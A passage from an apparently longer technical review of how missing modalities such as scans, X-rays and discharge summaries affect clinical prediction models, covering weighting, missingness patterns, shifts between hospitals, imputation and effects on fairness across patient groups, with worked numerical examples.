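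That larger estimate is hard to believe. When about 20% of patients have a disease, the uncertainty about whether a patient has it is 0.73 bits. The corrected parts add up to 0.57 bits, so the two modalities together would have to remove more than three quarters of that uncertainty. A model that could do that should have an AUROC well above 0.83. The researchers also warn that their calculation can be numerically unstable.

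The AUROCs are better evidence for their conclusion. Adding the X-ray changed the AUROC by about 0.01 in either direction, no more than the reported standard deviation. This comparison still assumes that the X-rays are missing at random (MAR). If doctors ordered X-rays for patients who were short of breath, and breathlessness does not show in an ECG, the weights are wrong. The weights can't be checked because no full set of X-rays exists. The result also applies only to patients already referred for a heart ultrasound, since nobody else had a diagnosis on file.

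### When a few patients carry most of the weight

Analysts often measure how unstable IPW is in a particular dataset by the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

In the three-site example, the 1,200 complete cases are worth 900. Now suppose Site 2 scans only 2% of its patients. Its 20 scanned patients each get a weight of 50, and eight of them represent all 400 group members at the site. Analysts often cap large weights to limit the damage:

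| Weights | Group's share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 920 |
| Capped at 10 | 15% | 463 |
| Uncapped | 25% | 78 |

With full weights, 920 scans provide about as much information as 78. Capping the weights limits this loss but leaves the group underrepresented, so the analyst has to choose between a biased estimate and an unreliable one. A larger dataset would help only if it included more scans from Site 2, not just more patients from Site 1.

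### Checking fairness on complete cases

A developer may want to know whether a model is equally accurate for two groups and have only complete cases on which to check. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, worked out how wrong the answer can be. They define the gap in accuracy as

gap = | average error in group 0 − average error in group 1 |,

and compare the gap among weighted complete cases with the gap in the whole population. With high probability, the difference between the two is no larger than the sum, over both groups, of a mismatch term and a sampling term.

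The mismatch term measures how much a group's weighted complete cases differ from the whole group. It is zero when the weights are correct, but bad weights can make it larger than using no weights would. The sampling term shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of complete cases in the group, and grows as the weights become more uneven. The smaller group therefore limits how precisely anyone can measure the gap. In the three-site example, the limit comes from the 210 group members with scans, however many other patients the developer adds.

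These bounds are loose. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group, they ran from 0 to 0.25 when the true gap was about 0.13, so even a developer with that much data could not have ruled out that the model was perfectly fair.

Zhang and Long also proved that, even with correct weights, the error must sometimes exceed a lower bound that shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The proof guarantees only about a 0.5% probability of exceeding the bound, but in their simulations the error exceeded it about 95% of the time.

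They then deleted values from two real datasets and compared several ways to estimate the weights. COMPAS contains the records of criminal defendants, and the model predicted who would be arrested again. ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease, supplied gene expression data, from which the model predicted the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. In both, the researchers compared accuracy for men and women. These are the average errors in the estimated gap when absence was MAR:

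| Source of the weights | COMPAS | ADNI |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.015 | 0.0038 |
| True probabilities | 0.011 | 0.0037 |
| Logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.0046 |
| Random forest | 0.015 | 0.0074 |
| Support vector machine | 0.465 | 0.0038 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.014 | 0.0039 |

The two columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column. In COMPAS, logistic regression did almost as well as the true probabilities, but it had the advantage of matching the formula the researchers used to delete the data. The support vector machine produced an error about 30 times as large as the error without weights. In ADNI, no method clearly improved on leaving the data unweighted, and the random forest nearly doubled the error.

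Zhang and Long suggest that flexible methods can do badly because they learn from records labeled only as complete or incomplete, and may become very good at telling the two apart without estimating probabilities accurately. Inverse probability weighting needs an accurate probability that each patient's record is complete. If a method estimates that probability as 0.01 when it is really 0.3, the patient gets a weight of 100 instead of 3.3.

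Weights that help one group can harm another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied a related technique that weights patients differently to make a model fairer, without accounting for missing data. In simulations with six types of classifier, the technique reduced underestimation of risk in one group but introduced it in another. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

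### When absence depends on something unrecorded

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients at Site 2 are ill. Doctors choose whom to scan based on suspicions they do not record, and they scan 120 of the ill patients and 180 of the others. The site still scans 30% of its patients, so each scanned patient still gets a weight of 3.33. The weighted data then contain 400 ill patients out of 1,000, twice the true number. Weighting restores the site's total to 1,000 patients but leaves the proportion who are ill at 40%, the same as among the scanned patients.

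Choi and colleagues repeated their XOR test with MNAR absence. This time X1 looked useful, with an AUROC of 0.80 among complete cases but 0.51 on the full data. The corrected estimate was still 0.80. When they made the absence of sound and images in the talks depend on the sound and images themselves, the corrected estimates were again about as wrong as the uncorrected ones. In their conference slides, they describe MNAR absence as an open question.

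An analyst cannot tell from the data why some patients have no scan, and can only calculate how much the estimated rate of illness depends on the reason. At Site 2, 40% of scanned patients are ill. If ill and healthy patients were equally likely to be scanned, the rate among all patients at the site is also 40%. If ill patients were twice as likely to be scanned, the rate is 25%, and if they were four times as likely, it is 14%.

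*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses causal graphs to determine which quantities in common fairness methods can be recovered from incomplete data. Developers can then avoid methods that depend on quantities that can't be recovered.

### When complete cases do little harm

Complete-case analysis sometimes works even when absence is MNAR. A diagnostic model estimates the chance of a disease Y given a patient's inputs X. Among complete cases, this chance is

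P(Y | X, complete) = P(Y | X) × P(complete | X, Y) / P(complete | X).

If completeness depends only on X, the last two terms are equal and cancel, which leaves the correct risk. Whether a scan is missing can depend on what it would have shown, because X can include the scan's contents, but it must not depend on the diagnosis except through X.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients have brain shrinkage, of whom 500 have the disease, and another 1,000 have no shrinkage, of whom 100 have the disease. Doctors scan 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. The complete cases then include 800 patients with shrinkage, of whom 400 have the disease, and 400 without it, of whom 40 have the disease. The risk of disease is 50% for patients with shrinkage and 10% for those without, the same as in the full population.

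Weighting can make this worse. An analyst who cannot see the missing scans might calculate the weights from the diagnosis, because 73% of ill patients have complete records but only 54% of healthy patients do. Each ill patient then counts as 1.36 and each healthy patient as 1.84, and the estimated risks fall to 43% and 8%. *Federated Learning with Incomplete Data* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulations with many sites. When data were MNAR but missingness did not depend on the outcome, complete-case analysis estimated the effect of the incomplete variable with a bias below 1%. Adding the outcome to the weighting model, with weights estimated from the pooled data, produced a bias of about 11%.

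Leaving out patients with incomplete records can bias results when an unrecorded factor affects both the outcome and whether the record is complete. Lin and Liu simulated three mechanisms in which a variable was missing not at random (MNAR) for 25% of cases. In the first, missingness depended only on the variable's own value. Complete-case regression correctly estimated the treatment effect as 1, while a standard imputation method averaged 1.057. In the second, an unrecorded cause of the outcome also made some records more likely to be complete. This biased complete-case regression, but an adjusted analysis still estimated the treatment effect correctly. In the third, missingness also depended on the treatment, and none of the methods they tried estimated the effect correctly.

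Leaving out incomplete records can bias a diagnostic model even when it doesn't bias an estimate of a treatment effect. In the second simulation, the average outcome for some patients was 0.5 too high among those with complete records. That error cancels when a researcher compares treated with untreated patients, but a model that predicts each patient's outcome would reproduce it in full.

Whether leaving out incomplete records causes bias also depends on the population the model is meant for. *Validity of Complete Case Analysis Depends on the Target Population* (2024) found that if data are missing only outside the population of interest, complete-case analysis of treatment effects is unbiased unless missingness is associated with the outcome. Dropping unscanned patients during development may therefore cause little bias when the model is used at a different hospital that scans everyone,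 provided scans and diagnoses are related in the same way at both sites.

Even under these conditions, the average accuracy among complete cases can differ from the average accuracy in the whole population. In the three-site example, the reported sensitivity would still be 85% instead of 78%. The model would also need an MRI, so it could not make predictions for anyone at Site 3. A separate model using only notes and blood results could learn from all 3,000 patients, and the group would make up 40% of its training data.

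## What happens when the model learns from the absence itself

Keeping patients with incomplete records gives a model more examples, but also lets it learn from which modalities each patient lacks. This usually improves predictions at the hospital that supplied the training data, but can cause large errors at a hospital that orders tests differently.

### How a network reads the observation pattern

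The direct way is to give the network the observation pattern M as an extra input. A network can also infer the pattern from zeros. Suppose the scan feature lies between 0.2 and 0.9 in every patient with a scan, and the developers enter 0 for everyone else. A common type of unit in a neural network can compute

max(0, 0.1 − scan feature),

which is 0.1 for a missing scan and 0 for any real one. The network has then built its own absence indicator. Filling the gaps with averages hides absence less well than it seems to, because a scan usually produces many numbers and hardly any real patient has the exact average for all of them.

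Using the pattern is mathematically sensible. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) writes the best possible prediction as a sum over patterns:

best prediction = Σ f_m(recorded data) × 1[M = m],

where the last term is 1 for the patient's own pattern m and 0 for all the others. Each pattern therefore has its own formula, f_m. The number of possible patterns doubles with every modality that can be missing, so some formulas have very few patients to learn from.

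The pattern of missing modalities can reveal a patient's hospital, for example if only one hospital in the dataset performs PET. It can also reveal how ill the patient looked to the clinician who ordered the tests.

### Fifty predicted cases where there are 120

Suppose Hospital A scans 200 of its 1,000 patients, and Hospital B has no scanner. The same share of patients is ill at both:

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
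|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, scanned | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Hospital A, not scanned | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Hospital A, total | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Hospital B, not scanned | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

A model trained at Hospital A that uses only the pattern of missing scans has an AUROC of 0.77 there. At Hospital B it assigns everyone a risk of 5%, so it predicts 50 cases when there are 120. If doctors refer only patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, they will refer nobody at Hospital B.

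Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from:

P(ill | recorded, M) = P(ill | recorded) × P(M | ill, recorded) / P(M | recorded).

Here "recorded" means the contents of the modalities on file. The first factor on the right describes the patients, and the fraction describes how the hospital decides whom to scan. At Hospital A, a third of ill patients and 80% of all patients have no scan, so the risk for a patient without a scan is 0.12 × 0.333 / 0.8 = 0.05. At Hospital B nobody has a scan, so the fraction is 1 and the risk stays at 0.12.

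Other modalities do not remove the error. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, Hospital A's decision to scan is unrelated to the notes and blood results. A missing scan then multiplies the odds of illness by 0.39, because 33% of ill patients and 86% of healthy ones go unscanned. If an unscanned patient's notes and blood results indicate a 50% risk, the model lowers the estimate to 28%, which is correct at Hospital A but not at Hospital B.

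A model trained on both hospitals without site as an input learns the average risk for all unscanned patients, which is 8.9% because 160 of the 1,800 are ill. This is too high for Hospital A, where the model predicts 71 cases among the unscanned patients and there are 40, and too low for Hospital B, where it predicts 89 and there are 120. Adding site as an input corrects both predictions, but the model then has no basis for choosing between the two hospitals' risks at a third hospital.

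A change in scanning policy can cause the same problem within a single hospital. If Hospital A begins to scan everyone, the model that relies on whether a scan is missing will predict 400 cases instead of 120.

### The case for using absence as a signal

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a model might estimate: the risk given only the recorded values, P(Y | recorded), and the risk given both those values and the pattern of missingness, P(Y | recorded, M). For an unscanned patient at Hospital A with no other data, the first is 12% and the second is 5%. Both figures are correct, but a model can match only one of them.

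For example, staff may have no record of whether a patient with a head injury takes blood thinners, because a severe brain injury can leave the patient unable to tell them. A missing answer is therefore evidence of a brain injury, and a doctor would be unwise to ignore it.

The second quantity is also easier to estimate. With enough patients, a separate model for each missingness pattern gives the best possible predictions under any missingness mechanism, including MNAR. Standard methods such as multiple imputation are designed to estimate the first quantity, which may be impossible to recover when data are MNAR. Catoire and colleagues use this distinction to explain why some methods that give biased estimates of how variables are related can still predict well.

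The two quantities are equal when the missingness pattern carries no information about the outcome beyond what the recorded data provide. In that case, missingness indicators add nothing, which may be why their contribution was negligible in PIONeeR.

The head injury example also suggests that some kinds of missing data keep their meaning across hospitals better than others. Severe brain injuries stop patients from answering questions at any hospital, whereas the threshold for ordering a scan depends on local habits and equipment. But staff with access to pharmacy records might know which drugs an unconscious patient takes, so a missing answer at their hospital would mean something different.

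### Building absence into the model

Liang and colleagues designed a network that uses the pattern at several stages. In the November 2026 version of their paper, the main dataset is a cohort of 20,000 patients from MIMIC-IV. All of them have structured records, such as diagnoses and laboratory results, and some also have chest X-rays, radiology reports or discharge summaries. Liang and colleagues report these outcomes for the five common patterns:

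| On file besides structured records | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | Intensive care within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| Radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| Report and summary | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% |
| Report, summary and X-ray | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Patients with only a radiology report had the fewest readmissions, so having more modalities does not always mean a higher risk. Not all the differences reflect clinicians' judgement, either. The cohort covers 2008 to 2019, but the X-ray collection covers 2011 to 2016 and includes only patients who had an X-ray in the emergency department. A missing X-ray may therefore mean only that the patient came in outside those years, a signal that would not exist at a hospital using the model.

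The method first turns each modality k into a list of 16 numbers, e_k. A small network then turns the pattern into a list of its own:

z = network(M).

This list is the pattern embedding. Another network predicts the pattern from z, and training penalizes its errors, so z must retain the information about what is missing.

The next step is gating, which adjusts how much each modality counts:

gated e_k = M_k × σ(W_k z + b_k) ⊙ e_k.

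M_k is the observation pattern's entry for modality k. The function σ converts each number to a value between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and the model learns W_k and b_k during training. A number from the discharge summary might keep 90% of its value when there is an X-ray and 40% when there isn't. An attention layer, which learns how much each modality should influence the others, combines the gated lists into a single representation of the patient.

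During training, the method also hides a modality that the patient has and tries to reconstruct its list from the others. The penalty is

2 − 2 × cosine similarity(reconstructed list, actual list),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 4 when they point in opposite directions. The earlier version of the paper used squared distance and a second term that separated each patient's reconstruction from those of other patients. Either way, the network can learn only from patients who have the modality, so nothing checks its reconstructions for patients who never had it.

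The last step, which the researchers call a rectifier, corrects the predicted risks p after training. For each pattern m, it calculates the average error among held-out patients:

τ(m) = average of (outcome − p) over patients with M = m.

If the absolute value of τ(m) exceeds a chosen threshold, the method adds τ(m) to the predicted risk of every patient with that pattern. In the paper's example, the model underestimates readmission by 8 percentage points for one pattern, so the method raises a predicted risk of 30% to 38%.

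Suppose the model gives unscanned patients at Hospital A an average risk of 12%. Since only 5% of them are ill, τ is −0.07, and the correction lowers the average to 5%. If the developers keep this correction at Hospital B, it lowers an accurate forecast of 120 cases to 50. If they recalculate it from Hospital B's patients, it is zero. The rectifier could be an easy way to adapt a model to a new hospital, but only if that hospital has enough patients with known outcomes.

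This step is unreliable for rare patterns. In the cohort, only five patients had an X-ray but neither kind of text, and all five returned to hospital within 30 days. An average over so few patients is a very unreliable estimate. Liang and colleagues apply no correction to patterns that do not occur in the validation data, but a pattern with only one or two patients could still get a large correction.

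They interpret τ as a treatment effect, in line with the arrow from M to the outcome in their causal graph. The calculation cannot establish this, because an average error of 8 points could equally mean that clinicians noticed something that is not in the record.

### Why the reported gains became smaller

The version that Liang and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference reported much larger improvements. These are the AUROCs of the strongest competing method and of theirs, with the relative gain in brackets:

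| Prediction | 2025 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 0.799 to 0.866 (8.4%) | 0.741 to 0.773 (4.3%) |
| MIMIC-IV, intensive care | 0.869 to 0.982 (13.1%) | 0.845 to 0.868 (2.7%) |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 0.905 to 0.947 (4.7%) | 0.950 to 0.957 (0.7%) |
| eICU, readmission | 0.817 to 0.929 (13.8%) | 0.801 to 0.819 (2.2%) |
| eICU, death | 0.933 to 0.938 (0.5%) | 0.928 to 0.946 (1.9%) |

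eICU is a collection of intensive care records from 208 US hospitals. The largest gain for readmission in 2025 (13.8%) came from eICU, and the largest in 2026 (4.3%) came from MIMIC-IV. On eICU alone, the gain for readmission fell from 13.8% to 2.2%.

The researchers do not explain the change in the newer version, and too much else changed to isolate a cause. The 2025 MIMIC-IV cohort consisted of adults with a single intensive care stay, while the new one includes only adults who left hospital alive after their first recorded admission, whether or not they needed intensive care. The share with an X-ray fell from 26.1% to 6.8%. The researchers also replaced the encoders, changed the definition of death, and tested on a fixed set of 4,000 patients instead of using cross-validation.

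The 2025 figures are also inconsistent with each other. The headline AUROCs for readmission and intensive care on MIMIC-IV match, to four decimal places, those in another table for the 931 patients with every modality. The method scored lower on every other pattern in that table. In a separate analysis of the model's settings, no AUROC exceeded 0.779, which is below all five headline results. The headline results may cover only patients with complete data, but this is not stated in either version.

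The smaller gains are more credible, but some are uncertain. For readmission, the 95% confidence interval is 0.751 to 0.794 for the new method and 0.718 to 0.763 for its closest competitor. The overlap does not rule out a real difference, because both methods were tested on the same patients.

It is harder to determine how much of the gain comes from absence itself. Replacing simple fusion with the pattern-based version raised the AUROC by 0.029 for readmission and 0.036 for intensive care, but this step introduced gating and attention along with the pattern. The rectifier is more informative because it adds the same amount for every patient with a given pattern, which cannot change how those patients rank among themselves. The 0.019 it added to the AUROC for intensive care must therefore come from ranking patients with different patterns against each other. This part of the gain is especially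 likely to disappear at a hospital where clinicians order tests differently.

### Whether the discharge summary exists yet

A model can use a modality, or its absence, only if the hospital knows about it when the prediction is needed. Clinicians complete a discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay, which makes it a questionable input for some of these predictions:

| Prediction | When a doctor would need it | Discharge summary at that time |
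|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (2025) | During the stay | Not yet complete |
| Readmission or intensive care after discharge (both versions) | At discharge | Complete for some patients |
| Death within 90 days of discharge (2026) | At discharge | Complete for some patients |

The first row is the most serious case. If a patient died in hospital, the summary is likely to mention the death, so a model that uses it as input may be extracting the outcome instead of predicting it. The newer version avoids this by including only patients who left hospital alive and counting deaths after discharge.

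It still accepts summaries and radiology reports filed up to 24 hours after discharge. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are therefore retrospective and not limited to what was available at the time. In a few cases, a clinician might even finish the summary after the patient has died, because deaths on the day of discharge count as positive.

Like delayed scans, late summaries change the observation pattern. Suppose a patient has a radiology report at discharge, and the summary arrives ten hours later. In the training data, this patient belongs to the group with both documents, which has a readmission rate of 14.4%. A doctor who runs the model at discharge could enter only the report, a pattern with a rate of 8.7%. The model could then underestimate the patient's risk because the summary was not finished.

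### Treating the pattern as spurious

*Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* presents CaD, a method that instead treats the link between a modality's absence and the outcome as a bias that the model should not learn.

The researchers first measured this link in MIMIC-IV. They recorded which of six modalities each patient had and found 47 patterns in the data for predicting death. About 29% of the patients who survived had patterns with a normalized entropy below 0.2, which means the outcome was close to certain (at 0, all patients with the same pattern have the same outcome). This may overstate the bias, because when few patients die, nearly all patients with a given pattern can survive even if the pattern has nothing to do with health.

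In their causal graph, an unrecorded factor Z, such as demographics or the way a hospital acquires data, affects both the pattern and the outcome. An ordinary model implicitly averages over Z as it occurs among patients with the same record:

ordinary risk = Σ P(Y | recorded, z) × P(z | recorded, M).

CaD aims for a different average, known as a backdoor adjustment:

adjusted risk = Σ P(Y | recorded, z) × P(z | M).

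Suppose that a scan showing shrinkage means a 60% risk of disease in older patients and a 20% risk in younger ones. If 90% of patients with such a scan are older, the ordinary risk is 56%. If half of all scanned patients are older, weighting the two risks by that age mix gives an adjusted risk of 40%. The adjustment removes the influence of age on the finding, but the true rate among patients with that scan is still 56%, so a model that made this adjustment exactly would be poorly calibrated at the hospital that trained it.

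Because Z is unrecorded, CaD approximates it. It takes patients with complete data, hides one modality at random, and groups the resulting representations into typical profiles (64 for MIMIC-IV). It then adds a weighted average of these profiles to each patient's representation. Because the modality is hidden at random, the profiles reflect the information a network loses when a modality is missing, but not which patients clinicians choose not to test.

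A second module separates features that the researchers regard as causal from those they regard as biased. It runs two copies of a network that links patients to their modalities, and divides the weight of each link between the copies. The biased copy trains with the loss

(1 − p^q) / q, with q = 0.7,

where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Compared with the usual loss, this puts more emphasis on patients the copy already predicts well, so it tends to learn easy shortcuts. The method then combines one patient's causal features with another patient's biased features, and trains the main classifier to predict the first patient's outcome anyway. The classifier still receives both sets of features when it makes a prediction, so the method depends on this swapping to teach it to ignore the biased ones.

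The researchers added CaD to several existing networks. These are the AUROCs for MUSE, the strongest of them:

| Prediction | MUSE | MUSE with CaD | Without the missingness module |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, death | 0.900 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 0.715 | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| eICU, death | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.940 |
| eICU, readmission | 0.771 | 0.802 | 0.793 |
| ADNI, diagnosis | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.937 |

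The missingness module accounts for less than a third of the gain in every row. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of missing data in these datasets, and found that the module helped more as they removed more data. Improvements were smaller on a fourth dataset, which has only 89 patients with an irregular heartbeat.

The researchers also simulated non-random absence. Younger and less severely ill patients lost modalities more often. Before scaling, laboratory results were missing for 30% of young patients with mild illness and 8% of old patients with severe illness. The researchers call this missing not at random (MNAR), although it is missing at random (MAR) if the dataset records age and severity. All the methods did worse than under random absence. CaD kept an advantage while less than half the data was missing, and it had a higher AUROC in all six patient groups when 30%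 was missing.

These results show that CaD is a better network on these datasets, but they do not show that absence was misleading the original networks. The training and test data came from the same dataset, so a link between absence and outcome holds in both. Removing a useful signal should then lower accuracy, so the reported improvement probably comes from something else, such as the extra network or the training on swapped features.

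### What theory predicts when the pattern changes

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies what happens when patients and outcomes stay the same but the reasons for missing data change. In one US healthcare provider's records, 40.5% of the 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 were marked as vaccinated, while public data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. The records probably missed many people who were vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the data would change overnight while the patients' health stayed the same.

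They prove that indicators can solve part of this problem. If absence is unrelated to the patient, or depends only on facts recorded for everyone, then

P(Y | recorded, M) at the old site = P(Y | recorded, M) at the new site.

The best model is then the same at both sites, although developers may still have to reweight the training data if their model is too simple to fit every pattern. The two hospitals in the example violate the condition, because patients without a scan have a 5% risk at Hospital A and a 12% risk at the other. The risks differ because Hospital A's doctors acted on suspicions they did not record. If they had chosen whom to scan at random, the risk would have been 12% at both.

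Zeros without indicators can be worse than no model at all. Zhou and colleagues give a general example, which works with these numbers. A measurement X1 has a variance of 1, as does each noise term, and

X2 = −3 × X1 + noise,
Y = 3 × X1 + X2 + noise.

A hospital that records both measurements learns the correct formula for Y. A second hospital never records X1 and enters zeros, so the same model predicts Y from X2 alone:

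| Prediction at the second hospital | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The first hospital's model | 10 |
| The average of Y for everyone | 2 |
| The best model without X1 (0.1 × X2) | 1.9 |

The imported model's error is five times that of a constant guess. A missingness indicator would not help, because every patient at the first hospital has X1, so the network could never learn how to use the indicator.

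When both sites record a feature at least sometimes, developers can correct for different amounts of missing data without knowing how much is missing at either. Since the patients are the same, the share of nonzero values changes only with the share recorded:

nonzero share at new site / nonzero share at old site = (1 − missing rate at new site) / (1 − missing rate at old site).

If the new form doubled the share of patients marked as vaccinated, this ratio would be 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that these ratios are enough to find the best model for the new site. Their proof assumes that each feature goes missing independently of everything else, so it doesn't cover tests that doctors order because they suspect a disease.

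### When to use the pattern and when to leave it out

Whether a model should use missingness as a signal depends on whether P(M | ill, recorded), the probability of a missingness pattern given illness and the recorded data, will stay the same where the model is used. If a hospital's ordering habits are stable, the pattern contains real information and discarding it reduces accuracy, but the same pattern misleads the model at a hospital with different equipment or habits. Developers should also exclude from this signal any gaps that arose only when researchers assembled the dataset, such as the years without X-rays in MIMIC-IV.

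The feedback loop in which low predicted risk discourages testing can also change what a missing scan indicates. At Hospital A, more of the unscanned patients would then be ill, and a risk estimate of 5% would be too low.

Dropping the indicators does not remove the pattern, because the network can still recognize the zeros. Training a separate model on the 800 unscanned patients doesn't help either, since it learns the same 5% risk. Hospital B needs a model trained on all 1,000 of Hospital A's patients with every scan removed, so that it learns the correct risk of 12%. Hiding only some of the scans corrects part of the error. If the developers hide a random quarter of them, 60 of the 850 patients without a visible scan are ill, and the model learns a risk of 7.1%.

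Removing the scans works even though the scans at Hospital A are MNAR, because the new model never needs the missing ones. But the approach still requires correct diagnoses for the unscanned patients, and notes and blood results must relate to disease in the same way at both hospitals. If a doctor at Hospital A writes "MRI ordered" in the notes, the model can still learn the pattern of missing scans from the text.

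Neither Liang and colleagues nor the CaD researchers report how their models perform at hospitals left out of training. A developer could measure this with eICU by training a model on some of its 208 hospitals and testing it on others where clinicians record different kinds of data.

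## What happens when the missing modality is filled in

A model built for complete records needs a substitute for a missing scan. Developers can supply one in several ways, each of which assumes something about the patients who were not scanned.

### What each substitute assumes

Filling in a missing modality with zeros is the simplest approach, but the model processes the zeros as real measurements. This can shift a patient's score or reveal which modalities were missing.

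Filling in missing scan features with the median gives every unscanned patient the middle value among scanned patients. If scans are missing completely at random (MCAR), that is a fair guess for a typical patient. If doctors mostly scan people who look ill, the median reflects a sicker group, and healthy patients without a scan are given the features of a sick one.

Multiple imputation uses the patient's other data to fill in missing values. In the common version, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), a program first fills every gap with the median. It then takes one incomplete variable at a time, predicts it from all the others with a regression, and replaces the filled-in values with random draws around the prediction. Several rounds produce one complete dataset. The program repeats this perhaps ten times, and developers train a model on each dataset and average the predictions.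 The random draws preserve the uncertainty about each missing value, which a median hides. Standard MICE assumes MAR, which here means it assumes that an unscanned patient has the same range of possible scans as scanned patients with the same recorded data.

A learned placeholder is a list of numbers that stands in for the missing modality, such as a scan, in every patient who lacks it. Training adjusts these numbers along with the network's other weights, so they end up at the values that give the best predictions for training patients without a scan. Developers often create such patients by hiding scans at random from patients who have them, so the placeholder suits people who resemble the patients of well-equipped hospitals.

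A generator produces the missing modality itself, or the encoder's list of numbers for it, from the modalities on file. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Masked autoencoders, which researchers have tried in autism diagnosis, learn by hiding recorded data and reconstructing them. As with the reconstructions in Liang and colleagues' network, training can check the output only for patients who had a real scan. The generator therefore learns

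P(scan | notes, blood, MRI present),

but an unscanned patient needs

P(scan | notes, blood, MRI missing).

If the absence of an MRI depends only on a patient's notes and blood results, then among patients with the same notes and results, those without a scan would have the same distribution of MRI findings as those with one. Nobody can check this at a site that never collects MRI.

A generated scan also adds no information about the patient. The generator computes it from the notes, the blood results and random numbers, so

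P(ill | notes, blood, generated scan) = P(ill | notes, blood).

Generating a missing scan may still improve predictions, because it makes a model trained on many scanned patients usable for an unscanned one. But it cannot reveal a lesion if the patient's other data contain no sign of it.

### How Hospital B's patients get Hospital A's scans

In the earlier example, Hospital A and Hospital B each have 1,000 memory patients. Hospital A scans all of its patients, and 200 of them have brain shrinkage. Hospital B scans none, although 400 of its patients have shrinkage. Suppose that at both hospitals 60% of patients with shrinkage and 10% of the others have the disease, and that the notes and blood results look the same for everyone. Hospital A then has 200 ill patients and Hospital B has 300.

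A generator trained at Hospital A learns that 20% of such patients have shrinkage. A diagnostic model trained there learns the correct risks of 60% and 10%, and flags anyone above 50%. These are the results at Hospital B:

| Scan given to the model | Cases predicted (300 in truth) | Ill patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real scan, if one existed | 300 | 240 |
| The likeliest scan for each patient | 100 | 0 |
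| One random plausible scan for each patient | 200 | 60 |
| Many random scans, with predictions averaged | 200 | 0 |

The most likely scan shows no shrinkage, because 80% of Hospital A's patients have none, so filling it in makes all of Hospital B's patients appear healthy. Filling in random scans gives 200 patients an image that shows shrinkage, but only 80 of them have it. Averaging over many scans, as multiple imputation does, gives every patient a risk of 20%, which matches the disease rate at Hospital A but is only two thirds of the rate at Hospital B.

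Notes that recorded how advanced each patient's illness was might help, because the generator could use that information if Hospital A had treated enough patients at the same stage. Sharper images would not help, since every generated scan could already pass for a real one.

Some designs strengthen the pull towards typical findings. Hou and colleagues propose a system that penalizes estimates far from the average of patients with complete data:

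penalty = max(0, |estimate − average| − κ × standard deviation),

where κ sets the tolerance. The penalty is meant to stop the network from inventing implausible anatomy. Suppose a brain region has an average volume of 3.5 ml and a standard deviation of 0.3 ml, and κ is 2. An estimate of 2.9 ml costs nothing, while 2.6 ml incurs a penalty of 0.3 even if it is correct. The patients with the most severe shrinkage are the likeliest to get estimates that are too close to normal.

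Hou and colleagues propose sending uncertain cases to a slower diffusion model. They measure uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the estimates. However, a network that has learned only from Hospital A could give nearly the same wrong estimate every time. Hou and colleagues have not yet reported results for the generated scans or for this routing.

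### Similar accuracy, opposite effects on Black patients

Earlier experiments by Jeanselme and colleagues show that the method used to fill in missing values can affect groups differently even when overall accuracy hardly changes. They ran 100 simulations, each with 10,000 people in a majority group and 100 in a minority group whose disease presented differently. Everyone had one measurement, but some people lacked a second. They removed data according to their three scenarios of clinical missingness, filled the gaps in several ways and trained a logistic regression on the completed data.

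When limited access caused the missing data, MICE had about the same overall AUROC whether or not its regressions included the patient's group. But the minority's AUROC differed by 0.1 between the two versions, and including the group gave a smaller gap between minority and majority. When guidelines fitted to the majority caused the missing data, leaving the group out worked better. Missingness indicators also helped the minority in one scenario and harmed it in another. Statisticians often recommend adding variables such as group to make MAR more plausible, but here doing so sometimes made the minority worse off.

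The researchers then used the 36,296 intensive care patients and 67 laboratory tests from MIMIC-III. They predicted death within seven days after the first day of intensive care, from the latest value of each test:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.748 |
| MICE | 0.742 |
| MICE with the patient's group | 0.738 |
| MICE with the patient's group and missingness indicators | 0.786 |

To see what these scores would mean for care, Jeanselme and colleagues supposed that the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk would get priority. Compared with ordinary MICE, adding the patient's group to the regressions would halve the number of Black patients given priority. It would also double the gap between Black and other patients in the share of deaths missed, to Black patients' disadvantage. The AUROCs of the two methods differ by 0.004, less than the standard deviation of 0.012, so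 a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

No method was best for every group. Adding the group produced the smallest gap in missed deaths between men and women, but the largest gaps by ethnicity and insurance. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers used a single split of the data, with about 3,600 test patients. They also measured the indicators' higher AUROC on test patients from the same database, where clinicians' ordering habits matched those in the training data.

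### Learned placeholders compared with zeros

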